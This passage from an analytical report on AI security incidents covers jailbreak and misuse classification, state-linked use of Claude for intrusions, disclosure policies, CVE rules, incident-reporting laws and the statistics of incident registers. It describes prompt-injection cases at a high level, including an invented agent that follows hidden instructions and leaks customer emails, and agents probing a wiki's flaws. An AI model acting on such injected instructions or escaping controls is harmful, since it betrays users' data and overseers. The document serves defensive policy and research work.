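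A register that covers limits on use can therefore include the case, with "limit not enforced" as the cause and "none known" under confidentiality, integrity and availability. It should not record 3 million breaches, because some of the images may have been lawful pictures of invented adults. Calling the whole episode a jailbreak would also be wrong without evidence that users had to get round a safeguard. That label would fit someone who evaded the restrictions of 14 January, and it fits Microsoft's allegation that members of Storm-2139 used stolen keys and special software to make sexual images of celebrities.

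The right remedy depends on the cause. X could have banned thousands of users and still left the feature open to everyone else, whereas restricting the feature affects all users. Ofcom's interest in whether X reassessed the risks is also sensible, because the most important decision was to release the feature.

### Two AI-assisted intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, known as GTG-1002, that it attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude against other organisations. Press reports based on Anthropic's account said that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical hacking work and that the campaign led to confirmed breaches.

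The evidence is in Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check, so its account would be stronger if victims or outside investigators confirmed it from their own records. The percentage of work attributed to the model also depends on what is counted. If a model issues 900 of the 1,000 commands in an attack while a person chooses every target and approves every stage, the model did 90% of the work by command count but made none of those decisions. Anyone who quotes "80–90%" in an incident record should state what the figure measures and should not treat it as a success rate.

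The second case is a breach of Mexican government systems, which MITRE added to ATT&CK, its catalogue of intrusions into ordinary networks, on 13 October 2026. The release notes call the breach "AI-assisted" but do not name a model or explain what the AI did. "Assisted" could mean anything from translating a phishing email to running commands on a government server. An editor working from MITRE's description should record the AI's role as unspecified and look for an account from the Mexican government or whoever investigated the breach.

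Of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents*, 197 describe AI that assisted a human, 67 describe semi-autonomous attacks, and 25 describe attacks that AI ran on its own.

### How to file criminal use

When a criminal uses a commercial model to break into an organisation, the organisation has suffered a security incident and the model's provider has a case of misuse to record. Such an attack does not require a breach of the provider's systems, and filing it as "Claude hacked" or "ChatGPT breached" would suggest that users' conversations were at risk.

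Keeping separate records also makes sense because the provider and the victim have different evidence. The provider can see what the attacker asked the model to do, but may not know whether the attack worked. The victim may have no sign that AI was involved, although it can see what the intruder reached. As in the Hugging Face case, the two records should share an event number.

| Situation | Record for the target | Record for the AI provider |
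|---|---|---|
| A criminal breaks in with help from a commercial model | Security incident | Misuse of the service; add "jailbreak" if the criminal got round a safeguard |
| The criminal used a stolen customer key | Security incident, with another for the key's owner | Misuse, through unauthorised access to a customer's account |
| The criminal ran an open model on private machines | Security incident, naming the model if known | None, because nobody used a provider's service |
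| Investigators suspect AI but cannot identify the model | Security incident, with AI use graded by the evidence | None until someone identifies the model |
| The attack fails | Attempted attack | Misuse |

Provider records will often be missing. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 170 of the 289 entries don't identify a model, so an editor cannot link them to a company's service. Conversely, a provider may announce that it has banned some hackers without identifying their targets. The editor can then record the misuse, but should add a security incident only if there is evidence that the hackers got into a real system.

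## Disclosing flaws and reporting incidents

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product normally tells the company that makes it. For outside researchers, this is mostly a matter of custom and company policy. A company that suffers an incident may be legally required to tell a regulator, its customers or both. One event can call for both kinds of report, and neither replaces the other. The vendor needs to know how the attacker got in so it can fix the flaw, while regulators and the people whose data the attacker took may need to know about the incident.

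### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. The finder usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, so the vendor cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Some vendors run a *bug bounty*, which pays for valid reports, and some promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules.

The procedure assumes that the vendor can reproduce the flaw, that the affected version has a number, that the fix removes the flaw, and that one vendor is responsible. All of these assumptions are less reliable for machine-learning models.

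An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may work only some of the time. Suppose an attack works once in 20 attempts on average. If a vendor tries it ten times, there is a 0.95^10 = 0.60 chance that every attempt fails, and the vendor may close the report as impossible to reproduce. Finders should state how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked. Fixes are hard to confirm for the same reason. If the vendor repeats the attack 100 times after a fix and it never works, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because an attack with that rate has a 0.97^100, or roughly 0.05, chance of failing all 100 times.

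Vendors can also change a hosted model or its system prompt without announcing it. An attack that worked on Monday may fail on Friday because of an unrelated change, then work again a month later. Only the vendor can retest the attack on the old version, and only if it kept a copy, whereas anyone can reinstall an old version of an ordinary software package. The finder should therefore record the model's exact name and the time of each attempt.

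A fix may block only one route of attack, as OpenAI's repair for ShadowLeak did. Publishing the details then helps attackers look for the next route, but keeping them secret leaves customers unaware of the remaining risk. If the weakness affects many companies' models, the finder also has to get all of them to agree on a publication date. Waiting for the slowest vendor leaves every company's customers exposed for longer, but publishing before that vendor has a fix puts its customers at risk.

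### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and tracked policy changes up to August 2025. About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. The remaining 36% had no public channel.

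Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models. The researchers counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
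| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, so percentages based on them can mislead. The paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17% in one place and 14% in another, but both figures represent a single acceptance.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that were described in terms of the damage they cause, so a researcher whose prompt injection opens another customer's files should begin the report by describing that access. Vendors most often excluded flaws because they had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session, which is often true. Anthropic, by contrast, extended its bug bounty to attacks on its safeguards.

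The study divides the vendors into 46 that explain how to report AI flaws, 115 that have a reporting channel but do not mention AI, and 103 that either have no channel or refuse such reports. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws may still act on them, as Cursor had done by fixing a prompt injection that let an attacker run code in its editor. The study measures what vendors publish, so it cannot show how they treat the reports they receive.

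Low pay was a smaller obstacle than might be expected. Of the 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

Someone who finds a flaw may also not know which company to tell. An application may inherit the flaw from a model that another company runs, and the application's maker may not reveal which model that is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports of such flaws or name their suppliers. Even a report that reaches the right company may not lead to a fix. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told several companies their language models could be manipulated with invisible characters, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

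### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. Under these rules, numbering authorities are not to decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. In practice, the decision depends on whether there is a particular product to name and whether the authority agrees the attack crossed a security boundary.

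| Flaw | CVE number? |
|---|---|
| A bug in AI software that people install, such as OpenClaw | Yes, normally |
| A prompt injection that steals data or runs code in a named product | Often, if the maker accepts it as a vulnerability |
| A flaw in a hosted service that the supplier has already fixed | Possible; Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number |
| A flaw in a company's private system, such as McKinsey's Lilli | No, normally |
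| A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text | Rarely |
| The general tendency of image classifiers to misjudge altered pictures | No, because it is a class of weakness, not a flaw in one product |

If a vendor refuses to assign a number to a flaw, the finder can appeal to a higher authority. But the authorities have a lot of discretion and may treat two similar prompt injections differently, so a missing number is weak evidence that a flaw was harmless.

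### Should AI flaws have their own system?

Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail". A CVE entry normally describes a bug that a programmer can find and repair, but evasion threatens almost any model that accepts inputs from strangers, so an entry for one more vulnerable model adds little. They would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how.

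The number of possible attacks is another difficulty. Each new input could be a separate attack, and a procedure that involves engineers, lawyers and press officers every time would be overwhelmed. The cause of an incident may also be impossible to trace, since it could be corrupted data, a reused model or faulty code. Owners often keep their models and data secret, so outsiders cannot check reports.

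The paper proposes that organisations collect harmful inputs in *disclosure datasets* and share them in batches, so that developers can prepare the next version of a model for all of them. An investigator could protect a secret model by identifying the root cause of an incident and reproducing it on a public model. An independent body would oversee the whole system.

There is also a good case against a separate database for AI flaws. As Piao and colleagues explain, a flaw that leaks customers' data can be treated as a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Many attacks on AI products also use ordinary flaws, such as the carelessly built web page in OpenClaw, so a second database would split one product's flaws between two lists. Companies already have tools that check their software against CVE entries. A separate database would also need people to maintain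 it, and AVID's list of vulnerabilities is already years behind.

Disclosure datasets also carry risks. A batch of working attacks would be valuable to criminals, and waiting to fill a batch delays the warning. These datasets are better suited to jailbreaks, where many small variations matter, than to a flaw that is currently leaking someone's email.

EchoLeak and OpenClaw both received usable CVE entries, although some of the labels fit poorly, so "doomed to fail" is too strong. It is probably best to keep CVE for flaws in products and add fields for the model's name, the date of testing, the number of successes and attempts, and any other models affected. Weaknesses shared by many models, with no single product to repair, need a separate record.

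### Who must report an incident

The main legal duties differ in nearly every respect. In the table, a *frontier* model is one of the largest, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU says a very capable general-purpose model has *systemic risk*, and its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in this category.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
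|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (applies now; enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No requirement to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No requirement to publish |
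| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (since 11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident | National incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; affected users too | Not automatically |
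| California's SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | No; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A serious safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No requirement to publish |
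| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | The organisation that decides how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Data-protection authority; affected people | Not automatically |
| California's data-breach law | Businesses that own or license the data | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days; 15 more to tell the Attorney General if over 500 residents are affected | Affected residents; Attorney General | The Attorney General posts sample notices |

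Two articles of the AI Act deal with serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls critical infrastructure, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft guidance as covering a system that "causes or may cause" such harm, but the Act's definition requires the incident to lead to harm, so a near miss may not need to be reported.

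The European Commission's page on the draft guidance gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the article will have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules, along with most of the obligations for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation does not name Article 73 in that delay. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

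The Commission has also been slow to explain the duty. It opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version by mid-2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the draft does not cover Article 55. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice for that article have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

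SB 53 defines reportable incidents particularly narrowly. It covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The data-breach laws apply to far more companies, because they do not depend on what kind of software failed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. The table may be out of date if that proposal has become law.

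### An invented case

Suppose a small company, Tidewell, sells a customer-service agent that shops install on their own computers. The agent runs on another company's frontier model. Norvale, a clothing retailer, uses the agent to answer customers in the EU and California.

At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, Tidewell discovers that someone hid instructions in a support request. The agent followed them and sent the attacker 2,000 customers' emails, 1,200 from people in the EU and 800 from Californians. Tidewell tells Norvale at 15:00 and releases a fix on Friday 5 February.

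| Duty | Does it apply? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for Tidewell | Warning by 09:00 on Tuesday; fuller notice by 09:00 on Thursday; final report by 19 February |
| GDPR | Yes, for Norvale, unless risk to customers is unlikely | Notice by 15:00 on Thursday; customers also, if the risk to them is high |
| California's data-breach law | Depends on what the emails contain | If it applies, Norvale tells Californians by 3 March |
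| AI Act, Article 73 | No | The high-risk rules have not started, and an ordinary customer-service agent is unlikely to be high-risk anyway |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Arguable, for the model's provider | It would have to learn of the leak and connect it to its model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The leak falls far below their thresholds |

In California, the duty to notify depends on the type of data. The law covers a name combined with certain details, such as a social security number or medical information, and an email address combined with a password that opens an account. A name and an email address alone are not enough. If most messages are complaints about late deliveries, Norvale may have to notify very few Californians or none. The GDPR has no such list, so the same messages are personal data in Europe.

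Tidewell's duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on how it sells the agent. The Act covers products and the remote processing they need to work, but not every service that customers reach through a website. If Tidewell offered the agent only as an online service, it might not have to report under the Act, but it would still have to tell Norvale about the breach.

None of these duties guarantees the public will learn that a prompt injection caused the leak. A Californian notice must describe what happened in general terms, and "an unauthorised party accessed customer emails" could be enough. Tidewell could request a CVE number for the flaw, which would give the editor of a register much more information.

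### Incidents outside every duty

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports, which left most of the world's AI systems outside any such scheme. Ordinary data-breach and cybersecurity laws cover some of the remaining cases. Even in the EU and California, these would often escape all the duties in the table:

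- a competitor copies a model's skills by sending it millions of queries
- a user jailbreaks a chatbot, and nobody suffers serious harm
- an agent deletes a small company's product designs, which contain no personal data
- an engineer stops an agent moments before it does damage
- researchers make an assistant leak files that they planted themselves

Some of these omissions are sensible, since regulators would gain little from a report of every jailbreak. Leaving out the deleted designs and the near miss is more serious, because those incidents show how an agent's permissions fail before anyone is injured.

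Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but may not require reports of future incidents. This is plausible because the Act defines incidents by the harm they cause, so an intrusion that the victim stops early may not count. The Act also regulates models that a provider places on the market. If all the agents that attacked Hugging Face had run on OpenAI's internal research model, and none on the model it sells, OpenAI could have argued more strongly that it had no duty to report.

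### Confidential reports and public learning

It makes sense to keep a first report confidential because it may describe a flaw that other customers have not yet fixed, or contain personal data about victims. Companies may also say less if they expect a competitor or a claimant's lawyer to read it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission tries to reduce that fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. MITRE's voluntary sharing scheme relies on anonymity for the same reason.

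These reasons weaken once the flaw is fixed and the victims know. Permanent secrecy stops other companies from learning how an attack worked, and it stops outsiders from checking whether the regulator acted or the company reported on time.

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers, who supplied the public details, counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents and found that some agents had tried to exploit flaws in the site. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but a spokesman declined to say when it had arrived. The law requires such reports "without undue delay", and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI complied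 without knowing the date. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to develop standards for when and how to report such incidents. OpenAI would then be helping to define what it should have reported while it was under investigation.

In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the accounts. This is a useful compromise, and AI regulators could do something similar after a fix by publishing the date, the kind of system, the attacker's route, the permissions involved and the effect. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a detailed account could identify one of them. California's annual summaries avoid this problem by combining incidents, but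 defenders cannot learn from a total which permission to remove. For a serious incident with many potential victims, it is usually better to name the company once disclosure no longer puts anyone at risk.

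## Counting incidents and reading trends

When a register gains 100 entries one year and 200 the next, AI systems have not necessarily become more dangerous. People may have used them more, or the register may have found a larger share of the cases. The count is the product of three quantities:

entries = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use or deployment in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of requests people send to a chatbot.

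### A doubled count and a halved rate

Suppose a register records leaks from one kind of AI office assistant.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded leaks | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
| Requests to the assistant | 10 million | 40 million | Quadrupled |
| Leaks per million requests | 10 | 5 | Halved |

An employee deciding whether to use the assistant should look at the rate, which has improved, but the staff who clean up after leaks have twice as much work.

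The calculation assumes that the register, which had 100 entries in the first year and 200 in the second, recorded the same share of leaks in both years. If it recorded 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, perhaps because a new law made companies report, there were 1,000 leaks each year, and the rate fell by three-quarters, from 100 per million requests to 25. If the share instead fell from 20% to 5%, leaks rose from 500 to 4,000, and the rate doubled from 50 per million requests to 100.

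Small changes in reporting can have a large effect on incident counts because a case has to pass several filters before it is counted. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell an outsider, and the people who run the register then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, 1.6% enter the register (0.5^6). If 60% pass each filter, 4.7% do, so the count triples without any change in harm.

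A register's software can also create duplicate entries. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a follow-up story published a week later as a second incident.

The number of reported driverless car crashes in the US has risen while the rate per mile has fallen. Companies have to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because the researchers extrapolated it from an industry group's yearly totals and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

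### Asking a question that has an answer

The question "Are AI incidents increasing?" is too vague to answer. Mengesha and colleagues start instead with a *monitoring question* in four parts, which they call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
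| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year |

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst then estimates both for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports.
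2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Entries in an incident register give only a lower bound on harm at the second level. Confidence in the answer can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

The analyst next compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure. This gives four possible trajectories.

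| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

These labels describe direction, not size. A "mitigating" problem can still harm more people every year, as in the office assistant example. The method also misses anything that rises and falls again within a period.

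To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of sets of random values from these ranges and classifies each set. A set is unclassifiable if either trend is nearly flat. When the sets disagree about the direction of a trend, a further adjustment gives more weight to "unclassifiable".

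### The chatbot result

No company publishes the number of conversations in question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied this percentage to all chatbots. They also used OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which implied that about 60% of responses to difficult conversations of this kind were undesirable until July 2025. The undesirable share then fell to 20%, and to 8% from October.

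This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses. The rate therefore fell to 0.56 of its earlier value:

(4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) = 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.56

The paper inverts this fraction, printing it as 3/1.7, but gives nearly the right answer, 0.55. The final classification is "mitigating" with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

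The direction of the trend is plausible, but it depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users largely cancels out of the rate. The rate then depends on OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond better, which the researchers extended to competitors that may not have improved. The percentages are also less meaningful than they look, because the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent even though one estimate was calculated from the other.

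### Entries are not events

The same case study shows that counting entries can be badly misleading. In it, an LLM estimated how many harms each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harms the entries described | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times as many |
| Estimated bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
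| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of the 2025 harms. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which sounds more like exposure than harm. The other assesses chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Counting entries gives one person's suicide the same weight as a statement about thousands of users, but adding up harms produces a total that depends on how an LLM read two documents.

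Mengesha and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the register's figures rise along with their own estimate. This is weak support, because a single OpenAI announcement would have raised the register's figures even if chatbots' behavior had not changed.

### When to abstain

The method works least well for attacks. A regulator can require a company to report crashes, but attackers do not report their attempts, and many failed attacks go unnoticed.

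| Risk event | What the sources show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches at large financial firms through AI-enabled attacks | Verizon's reports list 117 breaches of any kind at large firms in one year and 50 in the next, but 927 and then 1,300 across the whole sector | Unclassifiable |
| People losing money to deepfake investment scams | Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000; nobody knows how many deepfake approaches people received | Unclassifiable |

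In the first case, it is unclear even whether harm is rising or falling, because the firms that contribute data to Verizon change from year to year. None of Verizon's figures for the sector show which breaches involved AI.

Prompt injection would probably get the same result. A good question would be how many of the companies that receive an email with hidden instructions for their AI assistant lose data each year. The known demonstrations set no useful lower bound on the number of victims, and nobody can count the emails. The number of companies that have an assistant would be easier to use, but it would show only how many could be attacked. Abstaining is more useful than inventing a trend because it identifies the missing figure, which the providers of email and AI assistants are the most likely to have.

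### OWASP's 6,639 records

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) examines whether the risks experts consider most important are also the most common in public records. Lambros and Wilson both help lead OWASP's list, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, not an official release, and it has not been peer reviewed.

They collected 7,714 records and could label 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 came from CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV, and 342 from AIAAIC. Their 20 categories were the ten on the previous OWASP list, six new candidates, and four narrower risks that they later merged into broader ones. They say that three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each read every record and either chose a category or marked the record as out of scope.

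Such labels contain two kinds of error. *Precision* is the share of records filed under a category that really belong there. *Recall* is the share of the records belonging to a category that the classifier found. Suppose it files 100 records under prompt injection, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Only 80 of the 100 belong there. Those 80 are 40% of all the prompt injection records in the collection, so the total is 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200:

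estimate = observed × precision ÷ recall = 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 200

The estimate is sensitive to recall. It would be 400 if recall were 0.2 and 133 if recall were 0.6. The correction also covers only collected records, so it cannot be used to estimate how many prompt injections left no record.

Lambros and Wilson measured precision and recall using 1,200 records that one reviewer labelled by hand, plus 323 separate checks of precision. Precision, the share of assigned labels that were correct, ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

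Their statistical model makes the same kind of correction as the formula but uses a range of plausible values in place of each single number. The researchers drew 16,000 samples of the underlying rates from the model and used them to rank the categories. Most of the ranks are very uncertain, often spanning ten or more positions.

### How far the experts and the records agree

Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with both chance-level and moderate agreement. They excluded three categories whose records came almost entirely from one type of source.

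The largest disagreements were these, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Planting hostile text in an agent's long-term memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting the connections between agents and tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of AI as a weapon | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

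The working group converted both rankings to a common scale, standard deviations from the average, and then combined them, giving the experts' vote a weight of 0.75 and the records 0.25. A risk 1.5 standard deviations above average in the vote and 0.5 below average in the records scores 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.0. For the three categories left out of the comparison, the group used only the vote.

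In the combined result, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure tie for first. Excessive agency, supply-chain risks and poisoning come next, followed by the other five. The analysis cannot rank the last four relative to one another, although OWASP's published list gives each a position.

About 29 people answered the survey that supplied three-quarters of the weight. The announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) mentions contributions from "hundreds of AI security experts", which may be true of the whole document but is not the number of votes.

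### Are they incidents?

Most of these records are probably not incidents, although the same announcement describes them as thousands of real-world AI security incidents and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) calls them "6,639 real incidents". About 95% come from vulnerability databases, which normally describe flaws whether or not anyone exploited them. Some of the records do describe malicious packages, but Lambros and Wilson do not count these separately. The remaining 5% come from AIAAIC and may include controversies that were not incidents.

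The collection could also count the same flaw three times if CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV all list it and no one removed the duplicates. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the published data use internal identifiers instead of the original ones.

A count of flaws can still help someone choose what to test, since it shows where researchers keep finding mistakes. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a flaw in a program that nobody uses counts as much as one in a program with millions of users. Lambros and Wilson did not adjust for exposure, so even a perfect count would not show which risk causes the most harm per use.

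### Why prompt injection came twelfth

Lambros and Wilson suggest that fewer successful prompt injection attacks become public because companies defend against them so actively. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the same explanation from OWASP's list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

This explanation does not fit a database made up mostly of software flaws, though it would fit a record of successful attacks. EchoLeak received a CVE number without any known victims, and a company that blocks injected emails does not remove any entry from the database. Defences could lower the count indirectly if products became so secure that researchers found fewer ways in, but researchers have kept finding new routes into the major assistants.

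Lambros offers a better explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). Prompt injection often has no specific faulty software version and no patch, and the vendor may not accept that anything is broken. Vulnerability databases would therefore undercount it even if nobody defended against it. This fits Piao and colleagues' finding that some vendors' policies exclude prompt injection from the reports they accept.

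Prompt injection's rank may have been lowered further because each record went into only one category. An attack that used prompt injection to steal files could have ended up under sensitive information disclosure. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge a similar overlap between prompt injection and the exposure of hidden context.

Prompt injection's rank of twelfth is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 4 to 18 among 20 candidates, so it could belong near the top or near the bottom. The best conclusion is that these sources are badly suited to measuring it. Researchers could compare the explanations by looking at the private reports that vendors receive. If prompt injection is common there but rare in CVE, the choice of sources explains much of the gap.

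### Problems inside the analysis

Lambros and Wilson give two incompatible accounts of out-of-scope records. They first say that the three models could mark a record as out of scope, and by consensus did so for 2,394 of the 6,639. They later say that the classifier behind the ranking "never predicts" this label and puts every record in some category, including the 38% of the hand-checked set that belongs in none. They may be describing two different classifiers, since they also compare the three models with this one. If so, their account of how the three models labelled the records does not explain how they got the counts.

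Lambros and Wilson also wrongly describe most of the 2,394 records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as face-recognition errors and biased hiring tools. Only 342 records in the whole collection came from AIAAIC, so at least 2,052 of the 2,394 (86%) came from vulnerability databases, which list software flaws. They attribute the large number of records under "use of AI as a weapon" (863) to deepfakes and disinformation, but at least 521 of these must also have come from the vulnerability databases. More likely, the classifier put many ordinary software flaws in the wrong category.

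The paper's explanation of low precision is also confused. It says that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but removing noise lowers a count. If 100 records have a precision of 0.13, only 13 belong in the category. Low recall can then raise the estimate, but a recall of 0.4 would raise it only to about 33, and it would exceed 100 only if recall were below 0.13. Elsewhere, the paper describes the correction for categories above 50% precision as a downward nudge, which is the right direction for precision on its own. The mistake could be in the explanation and not in the model, which someone could check using the published code.

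The assumptions about the AIAAIC records may matter more. Nobody measured their precision, so the model starts from an average of 0.5. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody measured recall either, and the model assumes about 1%. Under the simple formula, each record in those categories would stand for 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 records, compared with two in the earlier example. The full model expresses this as a wide range, but a small number of news stories could still have a large influence. Misinformation may be an example. It rose from ninth to seventh on OWASP's list, which Help Net Security attributes to the incident data, and Lambros and Wilson concede that its rank in the records depends on AIAAIC. The AIAAIC records are the least reliable part of the data, but they may therefore be the source of its most visible effect on the list.

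The hand-checked set also has a weakness, because the reviewer saw the models' answers before making final decisions. The reviewer's first labels, made without seeing those answers, disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels disagreed on only 553 of the 1,200 records, or 46%. If both figures cover the full set, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of those changes were probably corrections, but a second reviewer would have to label the records independently to tell which.

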